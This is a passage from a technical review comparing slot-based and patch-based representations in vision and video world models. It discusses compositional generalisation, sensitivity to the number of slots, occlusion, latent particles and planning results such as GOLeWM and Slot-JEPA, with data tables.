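The main evidence comes from Kapl and colleagues, who tested how well networks answer questions about still images in which every object has an unfamiliar combination of properties. The images come from three simulated worlds. CLEVRTex has 192 combinations of shape, size and material. Super-CLEVR has 2,688 combinations of vehicle shape, size, material, colour and texture. The version of MOVi-C they used has 36 kinds of household object in three sizes, or 108 combinations.

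In each world, the researchers reserved 20% of the combinations for testing and made three training sets from the others. The easy set uses 80% of all combinations, the medium set 40% and the hard set 20%. At these percentages, models did as well on new Super-CLEVR objects as on familiar ones, so the researchers cut the percentages to 10%, 5% and 1% for that world. Every set, regardless of difficulty, has 40,000 training images of three to six objects, with about 42 questions per image.

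The patch code is DINOv2's output of 256 vectors. The slot code comes from DINOSAURv2, which groups those vectors into seven slots. A transformer reads one of these codes together with the question and picks an answer from a fixed list. The researchers used a small transformer with two layers and a large one with five.

The table gives accuracy on the withheld combinations. The slot columns show the difference from patches in percentage points. In the last column, the large network received a list of each object's true properties instead of an image code.

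| Training set | Patches, small network | Slots, small network | Patches, large network | Slots, large network | True properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRTex, easy | 69.5% | +7.0 | 85.4% | −2.9 | 99.2% |
| CLEVRTex, medium | 58.8% | +12.3 | 70.3% | +3.0 | 97.5% |
| CLEVRTex, hard | 50.0% | +5.6 | 55.4% | +0.1 | 76.2% |
| Super-CLEVR, easy | 60.9% | −0.3 | 68.1% | −3.5 | 93.3% |
| Super-CLEVR, medium | 57.0% | +1.6 | 63.0% | −2.2 | 91.6% |
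| Super-CLEVR, hard | 49.7% | +1.2 | 51.7% | +0.4 | 67.0% |
| MOVi-C, easy | 57.5% | +1.0 | 60.0% | −0.8 | 96.3% |
| MOVi-C, medium | 53.6% | +1.1 | 56.0% | −0.4 | 84.2% |
| MOVi-C, hard | 51.4% | +1.6 | 54.0% | 0.0 | 78.8% |

With the small network, slots did better in eight of the nine settings, though the gain exceeded two points only on CLEVRTex. On the medium CLEVRTex set, slots raised accuracy by 12.3 points on unseen combinations, but also by 6.3 points on familiar objects. About half of the advantage therefore seems to come from a representation that a small network can use more easily, rather than from better handling of new combinations.

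With the large network, slots lost most of their advantage. Patches scored 0.8 to 3.5 points higher on the three easy sets, and slots and patches nearly tied on the hard sets. Kapl and colleagues give one score per setting without a range over repeated runs, so the smallest differences may be noise. The clearest sign that slots helped the large network generalise again comes from the medium CLEVRTex set, where slots scored lower than patches on familiar objects (89.9% against 93.4%) but higher on new ones (73.3% against 70.3%).

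When the two codes nearly tie on the hard sets, both usually do poorly. A network given the question but no image scored between 41% and 48% on these sets. On MOVi-C, both codes beat it by just six points.

Even when given the true properties, the large network reached only 67.0% to 78.8% accuracy on new objects after training on the hard sets, compared with at least 95.8% on familiar objects in every world. The network that answers the questions can therefore fail to generalise even when its input separates objects and properties perfectly. The hard sets give it few combinations to learn from. Super-CLEVR's hard set has about 27 combinations for 21 shapes, so most shapes appear in only one or two. MOVi-C's has about 22 combinations (20% of 108) for 36 shapes, so at least 14 shapes can't appear in it, and the test must partly measure how a model handles shapes it has never trained on.

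On the easy sets, the encoders limited accuracy more than the question-answering network did. On MOVi-C, the network reached 96.3% accuracy when given the true properties, but only about 60% when given either encoder's output.

Kapl and colleagues repeated the comparison with SigLIP2, another pretrained vision model. Slots beat patches in every setting with the small network, by 1.5 to 9.7 points. With the large network, slots led by less than a point on the hard sets for CLEVRTex and MOVi-C, but trailed by 0.8 to 4.4 points on all three Super-CLEVR sets. The hard Super-CLEVR set is therefore an exception to the rule that slots match or beat patches on hard data.

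### Is the benefit just a shorter code?

Seven slots are a much shorter input than 256 patches, and a shorter input might be easier to learn from regardless of what its vectors contain. To test this, the researchers used k-means to reduce the patches to seven summary vectors. Accuracy fell by up to 16.5 points with the small network and up to 32.6 with the large one. With 128 vectors, accuracy was close to that of the full patch grid.

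They also shortened the patch code with cross-attention, in which seven learned queries each take a weighted average of the patches. Unlike Slot Attention, this doesn't make the outputs compete for patches. The shortened code was less accurate than slots in all nine settings with the small network and in seven of the nine with the large one. Expanding seven slots to 256 vectors in the same way didn't help either, so a shorter code alone doesn't explain the gains.

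Training might explain part of the slots' advantage, however. Kapl and colleagues trained a slot encoder for 300,000 steps on images from each training set but kept DINOv2 frozen, so the slots could have benefited from adapting to these simulated worlds. The cross-attention layer trained on the same images, but it learned by answering questions, whereas the slot encoder learned by reconstructing features. A closer control would be to replace Slot Attention with cross-attention inside the reconstruction model. Kapl and colleagues tried this too, and it performed worse, but they say it may have needed more tuning.

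The choice of seven slots probably put slots at a disadvantage. On CLEVRTex with the large network, eleven slots scored 85.7% on the easy set, 74.3% on the medium and 56.8% on the hard. All three scores are higher than those for patches, though not all by a clear margin. Five slots, too few for scenes of up to six objects, scored 71.9%, 65.3% and 51.0%.

### Less data or less computing power

The question-answering network needs about four times as much computation per training step with patches as with slots. On Super-CLEVR's easy set, patches needed 1.5 times the total computation to match the best result from slots, and ended 3.5 points ahead after using three times as much. On the hard sets, even three times the computation often wasn't enough for patches to overtake slots. These figures cover only the question-answering network. Training the slot encoder takes additional computation,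 which matters less if many later tasks can use the same encoder.

Slots also needed fewer labelled images than patches. Kapl and colleagues trained on between 1,024 and 40,000 images. On MOVi-C's easy set, slots beat patches at every training-set size when the network was small. When it was large, patches overtook slots only with all 40,000 images.

The variety of combinations in the training data mattered more than the number of images for both slots and patches. Nearly every model trained on 16,384 images from an easy set did at least as well on new combinations as the same model trained on all 40,000 images from the medium set. Adding combinations to the training data would therefore help more than switching between slots and patches, at least in these worlds.

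### Redrawing unfamiliar combinations

An earlier study, *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (Montero, Bowers and Malhotra, 2024), tested whether slot models can reconstruct new combinations rather than answer questions about them. It used images with a single object to compare Slot Attention with a Wasserstein autoencoder (WAE), which encodes the whole image as one vector.

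In the 3DShapes dataset, the researchers withheld half of the colours for one shape, a pill. The training data still included those colours on other shapes and the pill in the remaining colours. On the withheld images, Slot Attention's reconstruction error was 9.76, well below the level of 20 at which they say differences tend to become visible, while the WAE's was 180.34.

Slot Attention did worse on dSprites, a dataset of flat shapes, when it was trained without half of the heart's rotations. It seemed to identify the shape and its angle but drew the heart badly. The failure is clearer in the example images than in the average error of 3.06, which is below the level of 10 at which errors become visible on this dataset.

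Montero and colleagues suspected that the model hadn't learned some of the local features it needed. A heart has a small dip at the top, which turns with the heart. If no other shape has a similar edge at that angle, leaving hearts at that rotation out of training also removes a local feature that the decoder has to draw.

To test this explanation, they made a dataset from the twelve pentominoes, shapes built from five equal squares. All the shapes consist of straight lines and right angles, so for a new rotation of one shape, the model rarely needs a feature it hasn't learned in training. They withheld every rotation above 180 degrees for four of the shapes. The model, FgSeg, was a simplified version of Slot Attention with one slot for the foreground.

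FgSeg drew the withheld combinations well, with an error of 2.15 compared with 10.55 for the WAE. This supports the local-feature explanation, though the new dataset also had more shapes than dSprites. The WAE's failure suggests that the extra shapes alone weren't enough for a model to draw unseen combinations well.

FgSeg could even draw shapes that were absent from training. Its error was 2.47 with one shape withheld, 2.63 with three and 6.37 with six. The model had no chance to learn a concept of a shape it had never seen, so these results make it less likely that it succeeded by learning a general concept of each shape. It may instead have learned to assemble lines and corners.

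Montero and colleagues also trained classifiers to name the shape from FgSeg's code. A linear classifier couldn't do this reliably even for familiar images. A more flexible classifier was 97.7% accurate on familiar combinations and 49.9% accurate on the withheld rotations. The code contained enough information to redraw the shape, but a classifier trained on familiar rotations often couldn't recognise it at new ones. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a predictor or question-answering network will handle a new combination correctly.

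The researchers trained each model with only one random seed, after preliminary runs showed little variation. FgSeg has a single slot, so the pentomino results can't come from separating several objects. They could come from the position information in its encoder or the mask in its decoder, neither of which requires a set of slots.

### From still images to motion

Both studies use still images, so they can't show whether a model that encodes a new object correctly will also predict its motion correctly. Suppose that in training all cubes are metal and heavy, while balls can be metal or rubber. A slot model might encode a rubber cube's shape and material correctly, but its predictor could predict the motion of a heavy cube because every cube in training was heavy.

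Kim, Singh and colleagues (2023) came closer to this question in *Imagine the Unseen World*, with a benchmark of two-frame videos. Each scene has two objects, and a fixed rule turns the first frame into the second, for example by swapping the objects' shapes. As in the later study by Kapl and colleagues, the test objects have property combinations withheld from training. The table gives LPIPS (lower is better) for the predicted second frame after training on the easy, medium and hard sets, in that order.

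| World | Patches | Slots | True properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes | 0.008, 0.036, 0.233 | 0.053, 0.082, 0.183 | 0.001, 0.001, 0.006 |
| Plain 3D objects | 0.058, 0.126, 0.215 | 0.060, 0.053, 0.114 | 0.011, 0.014, 0.012 |
| Textured 3D objects | 0.253, 0.261, 0.295 | 0.343, 0.336, 0.359 | 0.141, 0.144, 0.140 |

Slots beat patches on the hard sets in the two simpler worlds and nearly halved the error for plain 3D objects. They lost at every level in the textured world, which Kim and colleagues attribute to Slot Attention's known difficulty in finding objects in visually complex scenes. Slots built on pretrained features later gained most in CLEVRTex, a world of this kind, although on a different task. That fits the view that how much slots help depends on how well they capture objects. However, the comparison between slots and patches isn't closely matched, since the patch model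 learned the whole task at once, while the slot model used a separate encoder, predictor and decoder.

Kim and colleagues also trained models on the smallest possible set, in which each shape always appeared in one colour and one size. Every model failed, including the one given the true properties. Such data can't show whether the rule depends on shape, colour or size, however the objects are encoded.

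*Dreamweaver* (Baek, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate the properties within each slot. Its model, which later did badly on Procgen games, divides each slot into eight blocks of 96 numbers. Each block has its own update network and takes its value from a small library of learned vectors shared by all slots. One block might come to represent colour and another the direction of motion. The model learns by predicting future frames, because reconstructing only the current frame requires little information about motion.

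After training, Baek and colleagues could exchange blocks between objects and generate a new video. Swapping one block exchanged the objects' colours, and replacing another changed how an object moved. They also withheld 10% of the combinations of shape, colour and direction from a dataset of moving sprites. The model could still generate some of these combinations, such as a cyan square moving left. The evidence is mainly selected videos. They report image-quality scores for block swaps in general, but not for any rival model. They also needed labelled videos and manual inspection to find out which block represented which property.

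A separate test did compare Dreamweaver with other models. A small network took each model's representation of the video as input and predicted a number that depended on the objects' shapes, colours and future positions. When the test objects had withheld combinations of properties, accuracy fell sharply for STEVE, which has ordinary slots, and for RSSM, which has a single vector. It held up for Dreamweaver and for SysBinder, an earlier model that also divides slots into blocks. SysBinder, which was trained by reconstruction, was accurate for the current frame but less accurate for later ones.

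This is the most direct evidence that separating objects isn't enough and that separating their properties helps. However, STEVE's slots had 64 numbers each, while Dreamweaver's had 768, so some of the difference in results may reflect capacity. The scenes were also simple, and Baek and colleagues say their method doesn't yet work on very complex ones.

Sehgal, Grayeli and colleagues (2023), in *Neurosymbolic Grounding for Compositional World Models*, separated properties by naming them. Their model, Cosmos, attaches a list of attributes such as "red" and "circle" to each object's vector. CLIP, a pretrained network, selects the values from a fixed vocabulary. Cosmos then uses these attributes to select which learned interaction rule to apply.

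Sehgal and colleagues tested Cosmos on block pushing with nine objects, three per scene. One test used new sets of familiar objects. A harder one added a rule that objects with a shared attribute move together, so pushing one red block also moved the other red blocks. Cosmos was better than a competing object-based model at predicting the next state and at planning. But designers have to know the relevant attributes in advance. Sehgal and colleagues also used a pretrained segmentation model to find the objects because Slot Attention struggled to separate them, so the results don't show what ordinary slots would achieve.

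Besides the blue balls that turned into squares, Kang and colleagues tested their video generator, which has no slots, on a more demanding motion task in which two balls collided at combinations of speeds absent from training. It predicted the outcome well when the withheld speeds lay within the training range, and badly when they lay outside it. A model without slots can therefore handle new combinations of continuous properties easily if training covers the surrounding values.

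None of these studies trains a slot model and a patch model on the same videos, withholds combinations of properties that affect motion, and then scores the objects' paths over a long rollout. Kang and colleagues' videos of red balls and blue squares would be an easy place to start. If a slot model also turned a blue ball into a square, that would show that separating objects is not enough to separate colour from shape.

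### More objects than in training

Handling more objects than in training is a different problem from handling unseen combinations of properties, since each extra object can be entirely familiar. Slot Attention can add slots at test time if it draws their starting values at random. Zadaianchuk and colleagues trained VideoSAUR with seven slots and then varied the number when testing it on real videos. Its masks got steadily worse with fewer slots but remained fairly good with up to twelve. This robustness is useful when nobody knows how many objects a video contains.

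How well a model generalises also depends on how it combines the inputs to each slot. Standard Slot Attention uses a weighted average, which keeps updates for large and small objects on the same scale but discards how much of the image each slot received. *Attention Normalization Impacts Cardinality Generalization in Slot Attention* (Krimmel and Achterhold, 2024) replaced the average with a scaled sum, which keeps that information. This improved image segmentation when there were more slots and objects than in training.

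Some video models lose this flexibility. In *Learning Object-Centric Video Models by Contrasting Sets* (2020), each slot has its own learned starting value, so the model can't generalise to scenes with more objects. Switching to random starting values made its predictions of future slots much worse.

Finding extra objects is also easier than predicting what they will do. For each object, C-SWM's predictor adds up one vector for each of the others. With six objects, each sum has five terms, but with ten it has nine and may be larger than any sum in training. There is some evidence from robot control that models can handle extra objects. Kapl and colleagues cite work by Haramati and colleagues in which an agent with separate object codes arranged more objects on a table than it had trained with. That result concerns choosing actions, so it doesn't show how accurate a long video rollout would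 be.

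## What the architectural assumptions cost, and what relaxing them costs

A trained slot model can often work with a few extra slots at test time. The number of slots used in training matters more because it affects which patches the model learns to group together.

### Too many slots or too few

If a model has fifteen slots and a video shows only a cube and a ball, the spare slots can stay empty, but they can also lower the reconstruction error by sharing the cube. The cube's mask then breaks into pieces, and the predictor has to keep those pieces moving together. With three slots and ten objects, some slots have to hold several objects, so one vector must describe several motions.

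Zimmermann, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) measured both failures in *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots*. They tested Slot Attention with 225 pairings of training and test slot counts on CLEVR, a dataset of simple 3D shapes. FG-ARI can give merged objects and split objects the same score, so they added two measures. Precision is the share of pixel pairs in the same slot that belong to the same object. Recall is the share of pixel pairs from the same object that end up in the same slot.

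Suppose two objects cover ten pixels each. A slot that merges them contains 190 pairs of pixels. In 90 of those pairs, both pixels belong to the same object, so precision is 47% and recall is 100%. If the model splits each object evenly between two slots, precision is 100%, but only 40 of the 90 same-object pairs stay together, so recall is 44%. The published measures also correct for chance.

The CLEVR scenes needed about eleven slots. Models trained with far more had high precision and low recall, which means they split objects. Models trained with far fewer scored badly on both measures, because they merged some objects and split others. Changing the number of slots at test time didn't fix either problem. Zimmermann and colleagues found much the same pattern in SAVi and in a model of 3D scenes.

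Two methods from 2026 add training steps to SlotContrast to reduce splitting. *From Vicious to Virtuous Cycles* (Seong, Moon and Heo, 2026) introduces synergistic representation learning (SRL). Early in training, SRL repeatedly finds the two most similar slots and pushes the less specialised one to spread its attention evenly, until it has done this for half of the slots. *Selective Synergistic Learning for Video Object-Centric Learning* (Moon and Heo, 2026) introduces SSync, which creates training labels from its own masks. If the active regions of two slots overlap by more than about two-thirds, SSync gives both the same label, so the model no longer learns to keep them apart.

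The table gives whole-video FG-ARI, then mBO, on MOVi-C, whose videos have up to eleven objects.

| Method | 7 slots | 11 slots | 15 slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast | 74.9%, 27.9% | 69.3%, 32.7% | 61.8%, 31.2% |
| SRL | 76.5%, 31.6% | 74.3%, 34.5% | 72.8%, 31.1% |
| SSync | 76.9%, 39.8% | 79.4%, 39.5% | 78.8%, 41.0% |

SlotContrast's FG-ARI fell by 13 points when the number of slots rose from seven to fifteen, while SSync's barely changed. SlotContrast had its best FG-ARI but its lowest mBO with seven slots, which is too few for the busiest scenes. A designer who chose the slot count by FG-ARI alone would therefore get worse masks.

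SSync replaces one setting with another, the overlap threshold at which slots merge. Moon and Heo used a different threshold for each dataset, although on MOVi-C every threshold they tried between 0.65 and 0.8 gave an FG-ARI of at least 78%.

### Textured and cluttered scenes

A striped box in front of a bookshelf is hard for a slot model to segment because the strongest edges lie inside the objects, so slots may follow stripes or patches of the background. Papa, Winther and Dittadi (2022) studied this problem in *Inductive Biases for Object-Centric Representations in the Presence of Complex Textures*, before pretrained features became common in slot models. They used style transfer to give objects complex textures while keeping the true masks. Changing the size of the latent code wasn't enough to fix the segmentation. A model that reconstructed each object's shape and appearance with a single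 module separated objects better.

Later models did much better on textured scenes. Moon and Heo list these whole-video scores, again with FG-ARI first and mBO second. YouTube-VIS consists of real videos.

| Model | MOVi-C | YouTube-VIS |
|---|---|---|
| SAVi (2021) | 22.2%, 13.6% | Not given |
| STEVE (2022) | 36.1%, 26.5% | 15.0%, 19.1% |
| VideoSAUR (2023) | 64.8%, 38.9% | 28.9%, 26.3% |
| SlotContrast (2024) | 69.3%, 32.7% | 38.0%, 33.7% |
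| SRL (2026) | 74.3%, 34.5% | 42.9%, 35.6% |
| SSync (2026) | 79.4%, 39.5% | 42.6%, 38.7% |

SAVi and STEVE reconstruct images, while the later models learn from the features of a large pretrained vision network, so much of the improvement depends on that network. Scores on real videos are still low. YouTube-VIS labels only a few prominent objects in each video, so its scores leave out many mistakes in the rest of the scene.

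Seong and colleagues trace the remaining errors to a conflict between the encoder's and decoder's maps of which patch belongs to which slot. The encoder's attention map follows edges closely but includes stray patches elsewhere in the frame. The decoder's masks are smoother but blur across edges, because averaging over the possibilities lowers squared error when the slots are noisy. The blurred reconstruction gives the encoder little information about where the edges are.

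SRL uses each map to correct the other. It compares every patch in a clip with every other patch, which takes a lot of memory. Four frames at the resolution used for YouTube-VIS contain 5,476 patches, or about 30 million ordered pairs. SSync avoids these comparisons by using the encoder's labels only near edges and the decoder's only inside objects. When Moon and Heo reversed these roles, FG-ARI on MOVi-C fell from 77.1% to 67.6%, slightly below the score with neither correction.

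On MOVi-C, SlotContrast's encoder masks broke into an average of 33 pieces per frame, while the true masks had about six. SRL reduced this to 21 and SSync to nine. For objects that a slot covered almost completely, SSync's masks also spilled 27% less area outside the object than SlotContrast's. In one memory test, SRL needed 70 GB per GPU, while SSync needed 27 GB, about 5% more than SlotContrast.

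### Do cleaner masks lead to better predictions?

All three papers test whether better slots improve dynamics prediction. They freeze each encoder, train SlotFormer on its slots, and compare the masks decoded from the predicted slots with the true future masks. On MOVi-C, SlotFormer takes 14 frames and predicts the next ten. Each table cell gives FG-ARI, then mBO.

| Source of slots | MOVi-C | MOVi-E | YouTube-VIS |
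|---|---|---|---|
| Feature reconstruction only | 50.7%, 25.9% | 70.6%, 24.3% | 27.4%, 28.9% |
| SlotContrast | 63.8%, 26.1% | 70.5%, 24.9% | 29.2%, 29.6% |
| SRL | 68.9%, 27.4% | 70.4%, 24.9% | 32.2%, 30.0% |
| SSync | 69.1%, 29.0% | 72.1%, 27.1% | 32.1%, 30.9% |

On MOVi-C, FG-ARI rose by 18.4 points between the first row and the last, but mBO rose by only 3.1. Results on MOVi-E, which has many small objects and a moving camera, improved little until SSync.

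These figures don't isolate motion prediction. A better encoder produces better masks in every frame, so its predicted masks can score higher even if SlotFormer forecasts movement no more accurately. On MOVi-C, SSync's advantage over feature reconstruction was larger for observed frames (79.4% against 49.7%) than for predicted ones. A control that left every object where it was last seen would show how much of the gain comes from predicting motion. The tables also include only slot models, so they can't show whether the improved slots beat patches.

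### Parts and wholes

Even a perfect segmentation method needs a rule for what counts as one object. Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of a tree, which could be one object or a collection of branches and leaves, depending on the task. In a slot model, the number of slots often determines which it is. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* reports that on COCO photographs, DINOSAUR matched individual objects best with 9 to 11 slots and object classes best with 7. It grouped related objects, such as several people, when it had too few slots, and split objects into parts when it had too many.

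One slot count applies to the whole scene, but a task can require different levels of detail in different parts of it. A robot picking up a mug may need the handle as a separate part but the table only as a whole. *Temporally Consistent Object-Centric Learning by Contrasting Slots* lists the lack of direct control over the level of detail as a limitation of SlotContrast. Labels for individual objects can help, but someone has to provide them, and Zimmermann and colleagues found that they only moderately reduced the splitting and merging of objects.

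An imperfect division of the scene into slots can be harmless. In three training runs of *GOLeWM* on Push-T, the mask of the slot that followed the block ranged from a small patch to most of the block. All three runs still reached the goal in at least 93% of attempts. The block moves rigidly, so a small part of it can reveal where the rest is, but this would fail for a rope or a piece of cloth.

### Shadows, liquids and backgrounds

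A decoder that draws slots separately forces a cube's shadow into either the cube's slot or the table's. If the shadow goes in the table's slot, that slot has to change whenever the cube moves, even though the table stays still. The predictor then has to learn an interaction between the cube and the table that exists only in the image.

One remedy is a transformer decoder that lets slots affect one another's appearance, which Brady and colleagues used for reflections. It needs an extra penalty to stop every slot from influencing every pixel, and the researchers didn't test it on video.

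Liquids violate more of the assumptions. When someone pours water, the stream breaks into drops that join a puddle, so there is no fixed number of objects and no identity to preserve. A patch grid can describe the water without dividing it into objects. Slot benchmarks give little evidence about how serious this problem is, because objects in the MOVi videos are rigid, as Seong and colleagues point out, and FG-ARI ignores the background.

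Backgrounds also use up slots. On MOVi-C, SlotContrast uses two or three of its eleven slots for the background, which leaves eight or nine for up to eleven objects. Repeated patterns can make this worse. Moon and Heo show examples in which earlier methods treated parts of a textured background as additional objects. A separate background code reduces this competition for slots, but it adds the assumption that a scene divides neatly into background and foreground.

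### Occlusion and swapped identities

When a person walks behind a car, the image contains no patches for the person's slot to match. The slot may then bind to something else, and a different slot may represent the person when they reappear. *Temporally Consistent Object-Centric Learning by Contrasting Slots* shows VideoSAUR with DINOv2 features making this kind of error in real videos where SlotContrast kept the same slot on the same object.

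The paper also measures the problem on MOVi-C videos in which objects disappear completely, scoring only those objects. The average overlap with the true masks was 21% for SlotContrast and 16% for a model trained with feature reconstruction alone. Each model scored 11 or 12 points lower than it did on MOVi-C as a whole. The contrastive loss therefore improves the masks but does not remove the added difficulty of occlusion.

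SlotContrast's learned starting values also improve FG-ARI on MOVi-E from 75.3% to 82.9%, but they fix the number of slots. The loss also relies on an object's description changing little between frames, which is less true when the object turns to show a different side.

### Fine detail in a small vector

SlotContrast's encoder for MOVi-C receives 576 patches of 384 numbers each and outputs eleven slots of 64 numbers each, about 0.3% as many numbers in total. That is plenty for a plain cube's position and colour, but it may not be enough for the exact outline of a tool or small print on a box.

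Block angle on Push-T is a useful test of such detail, because the planner has to bring the block within 20 degrees of the goal angle. *GOLeWM* compares how well a weighted sum of each model's code predicts the block's position and angle. The scores are correlations between the predicted and true values, so 1 is perfect.

| Code | Block position | Block angle |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM's patches | 0.997 | 0.979 |
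| *GOLeWM*'s slots | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| LeWM's single vector | 0.986 | 0.902 |
| *GOLeWM*'s global vector | 0.992 | 0.850 |

The slots give position slightly more accurately than the patches do, but angle less accurately. When a small network replaced the weighted sum, the correlation for angle from the block's slot alone rose from 0.934 to 0.976, so the slot did contain information about the angle that was harder to recover with a weighted sum. Combining the slots into a single global vector made the angle even harder to recover.

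Success on Push-T fell from 91.3% to 60.7% when Nam and colleagues replaced patches with slots. Here too, lost detail is unlikely to be the main reason, because Resani and Shi later recovered the block's angle from that encoder's slots to within about 1.5 degrees. Larger slots can hold more detail, but they make it easier for one slot to describe several objects, which weakens the pressure to separate them.

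### Adaptive slot counts and trained segmenters

Several methods drop the fixed slot count but keep the rest of the slot design. AdaSlot learns which slots to keep for each scene and penalises unnecessary ones. SOLV merges redundant slots by clustering, and MetaSlot removes duplicates using a learned codebook. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that such methods introduce new settings, and so partly move the problem to another stage.

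A model may not need a separate mechanism to adjust the number of slots it uses. In *Temporally Consistent Object-Centric Learning by Contrasting Slots*, the number of active slots in SlotContrast followed the distribution of true object counts on MOVi-C, apart from extra slots for the background. A model trained only to reconstruct features used nearly the same number every time. SlotContrast also had a higher single-frame FG-ARI than SOLV on MOVi-E (84.8% against 80.8%). These comparisons are only between the masks of slot models, so they don't show whether an adaptive slot count would help slots compete with patches.

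Another option is to take objects from a segmenter, a network trained to outline them, such as SAM2. A world model can then average the image features inside each outline to get one vector per object. The number of vectors can vary, and the outlines no longer depend on how well slots reconstruct the scene. SAM2 also stores information from earlier frames, which helps it follow an object as its appearance changes. Users can indicate in their prompts whether to outline a part or the whole object.

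This approach still assumes that the scene divides into separate regions, so shadows and liquids remain hard to represent. It also gives up learning objects from unlabelled video, because a segmenter like SAM2 is trained on labelled masks. Dyn-O provides the closest evidence on prediction, but its lead over patch-based models may come more from the SAM2 masks that guided its training than from its slots.

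### Latent particles

LPWM, the particle model of Daniel and colleagues, drops the assumption that one vector follows an object throughout a video. It also relaxes the assumption of a fixed count, because it creates many particles but can leave out transparent ones when it draws a frame. It still draws each particle separately and applies the same transition rule to all of them. A depth value determines which particle appears in front, and a single extra particle describes the background.

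In the earlier comparison with patches, both models inferred actions from the real future video. Daniel and colleagues also ran a stricter test in which both models generated possible futures from the first frames. The table gives Fréchet video distance (lower is better).

| Dataset | Patches | Particles |
|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros. | 277.4 | 196.0 |
| Sketchy, a real robot arm | 140.1 | 85.5 |
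| BAIR, a real robot arm | 164.4 | 163.9 |
| LanguageTable, robot with written instructions | 26.8 | 16.0 |
| Bridge, robot with written instructions | 146.9 | 47.8 |

The particle model did clearly better on four datasets and tied on BAIR. The two models are otherwise closely matched, so this is strong evidence that representing position, size and depth explicitly can help. However, the score compares the statistics of whole sets of videos and doesn't directly measure whether objects move correctly.

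Daniel and colleagues say LPWM depends on small camera movements and recurring kinds of scene, such as those in robotics or video games, and isn't yet suitable for general video. A patch model can accept general video, even if it needs far more video to learn well.

### Predicting the scene and its objects together

*GOLeWM*, from December 2026, removes the decoder, so it doesn't assume that objects can be drawn independently. It also encodes every frame separately instead of carrying slots forward. Learned starting values and a contrastive loss encourage each slot to pick out the same kind of content in every video, so the pusher might always go in slot 1. Slots still compete for patches, their number is still fixed, and they all still share one transition rule.

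Giving each slot a fixed visual role works because the same few objects appear in every video of a task. *GOLeWM* uses two slots for the simpler tasks and four for the others, and leaves occlusion and changing sets of objects to future work. Fixed roles would be much less helpful if a scene contained an unfamiliar object or two identical blocks.

*GOLeWM*'s slots beat DINO-WM's patches on average, and also beat the best single-vector rival, Sub-JEPA, by 92.9% to 86.1%. Sub-JEPA is similar to LeWM but applies its Gaussian penalty to smaller parts of the vector. The advantage of slots over Sub-JEPA was largest where a robot had to move a separate object, with scores of 96.1% to 89.0% on Push-T and 92.0% to 76.3% on OGBench-Cube. On the arm-pose task, the two were practically equal.

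Joint training also made the model fragile. In tests on Push-T with one run each, removing the penalty that keeps the global vectors spread out cut success from 98.3% to 1.3%. The slots therefore depended on a training signal from an unstructured summary of the scene.

### Fixed slots with moving masks

*Slot-JEPA*, from October 2026, addresses the loss of detail by separating what an object looks like from where it is. It extracts 16 slots from a few reference frames and then keeps them unchanged. Each later frame gets a new set of masks, and the model reconstructs the features of patch n at time t as

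z̄ₜₙ = Σₖ mₜₖₙ sₖ

where sₖ is slot k and mₜₖₙ is its share of the patch. The predictor forecasts only the masks. A slot vector no longer has to store an object's position and outline, and slot 2 refers to the same content in the current frame, the prediction and the goal. The full code has about 2.5% as many numbers as the patch grid.

The method keeps the fixed slot count and the softmax that makes slots share each patch. It also assumes that the scene's contents look roughly the same throughout. A block that changes colour or turns to show a new face may have no suitable slot. *Slot-JEPA* acknowledges that a slot can still merge several objects or split one, which could limit reasoning about parts and points of contact.

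Masks also allow a better measure of distance to the goal. Suppose one plan leaves the cube three squares from its goal and another leaves it ten. If neither predicted mask overlaps the goal mask, a square-by-square comparison gives both plans about the same error. *Slot-JEPA* uses optimal transport, which measures how far the predicted mask would have to move to match the goal mask. With squared distance, the two plans would score roughly 9 and 100.

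The table gives the percentage of 50 attempts that succeeded when each planner received only an image of the goal. The fourth row is a version of *Slot-JEPA* whose predictor uses only recent frames instead of retrieving relevant past events from a memory.

| Model | Two-Room | Maze | Push-T | Two-Room, new layouts | Maze, new layouts | New block shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM (patches) | 50 | 100 | 74 | 82 | 86 | 28 |
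| V-JEPA 2.1 (patches) | 50 | 94 | 58 | 50 | 86 | 46 |
| LeWM (one vector) | 80 | 98 | 88 | 52 | 88 | 30 |
| *Slot-JEPA*, recent frames only | 100 | 100 | 76 | 94 | 98 | 40 |
| *Slot-JEPA*, full model | 100 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 96 | 58 |

*Slot-JEPA* was much better in Two-Room even with the simpler predictor, but this was partly because its planner also used masks of fixed structures to avoid obstacles. On new block shapes, the simpler predictor version did slightly worse than V-JEPA 2.1's patches. The gain on those shapes came from the memory, which doesn't require slots in principle.

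In a test of 108 tasks with a simulated robot arm, V-JEPA 2.1's patches succeeded on 35.2%, patches with the memory predictor on 58.3%, and the full *Slot-JEPA* on 86.1%. The last step changed both the representation and the distance measure. On the 18 reaching tasks, the researchers also tested *Slot-JEPA* without optimal transport. It scored 88.9%, the same as patches with the memory predictor, compared with 100% when it used transport. Both versions that scored 88.9% had some guidance from the true goal position. The sample is small, but it suggests that the masks helped mainly by making a better distance measure for planning possible.

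### What unstructured models pay instead

Advocates of slots reply that unstructured models have drawbacks too, because they have to learn from data what a slot model assumes. Daniel and colleagues note that large video generators can take thousands of GPU hours to train. Their compact particle model reached a Fréchet distance of 89.4 on a low-resolution version of BAIR, about the same as larger generators. Kang and colleagues' results also fit this argument, since their generator needed training on dozens of combinations of object types before it handled most new combinations well.

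*GOLeWM* also supports the reply. Its model learned only from recordings of its four tasks, yet had a higher average success rate than DINO-WM, whose DINOv2 features come from training on 142 million images. But Sub-JEPA, which has no slots, also beat DINO-WM's average without pretraining, so a model doesn't always need object structure to do well without pretraining.

Many slot models also depend on large-scale pretraining. SlotContrast, SRL and SSync all use DINOv2. *Slot-JEPA* starts from a V-JEPA 2.1 encoder distilled from a two-billion-parameter network, then trains for another 30 hours on eight GPUs. These models save compute later, when a predictor processes a few slots or masks instead of hundreds of patches.

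Saanum and colleagues expect a shared code to let a model reuse what it learns about one object for others, and slots may also give up some of this reuse. The argument for slots is strongest for robot tasks with few recordings and a small, stable set of rigid objects. It is weaker for general video, where data are plentiful and scenes more often break the assumptions that make slots efficient.
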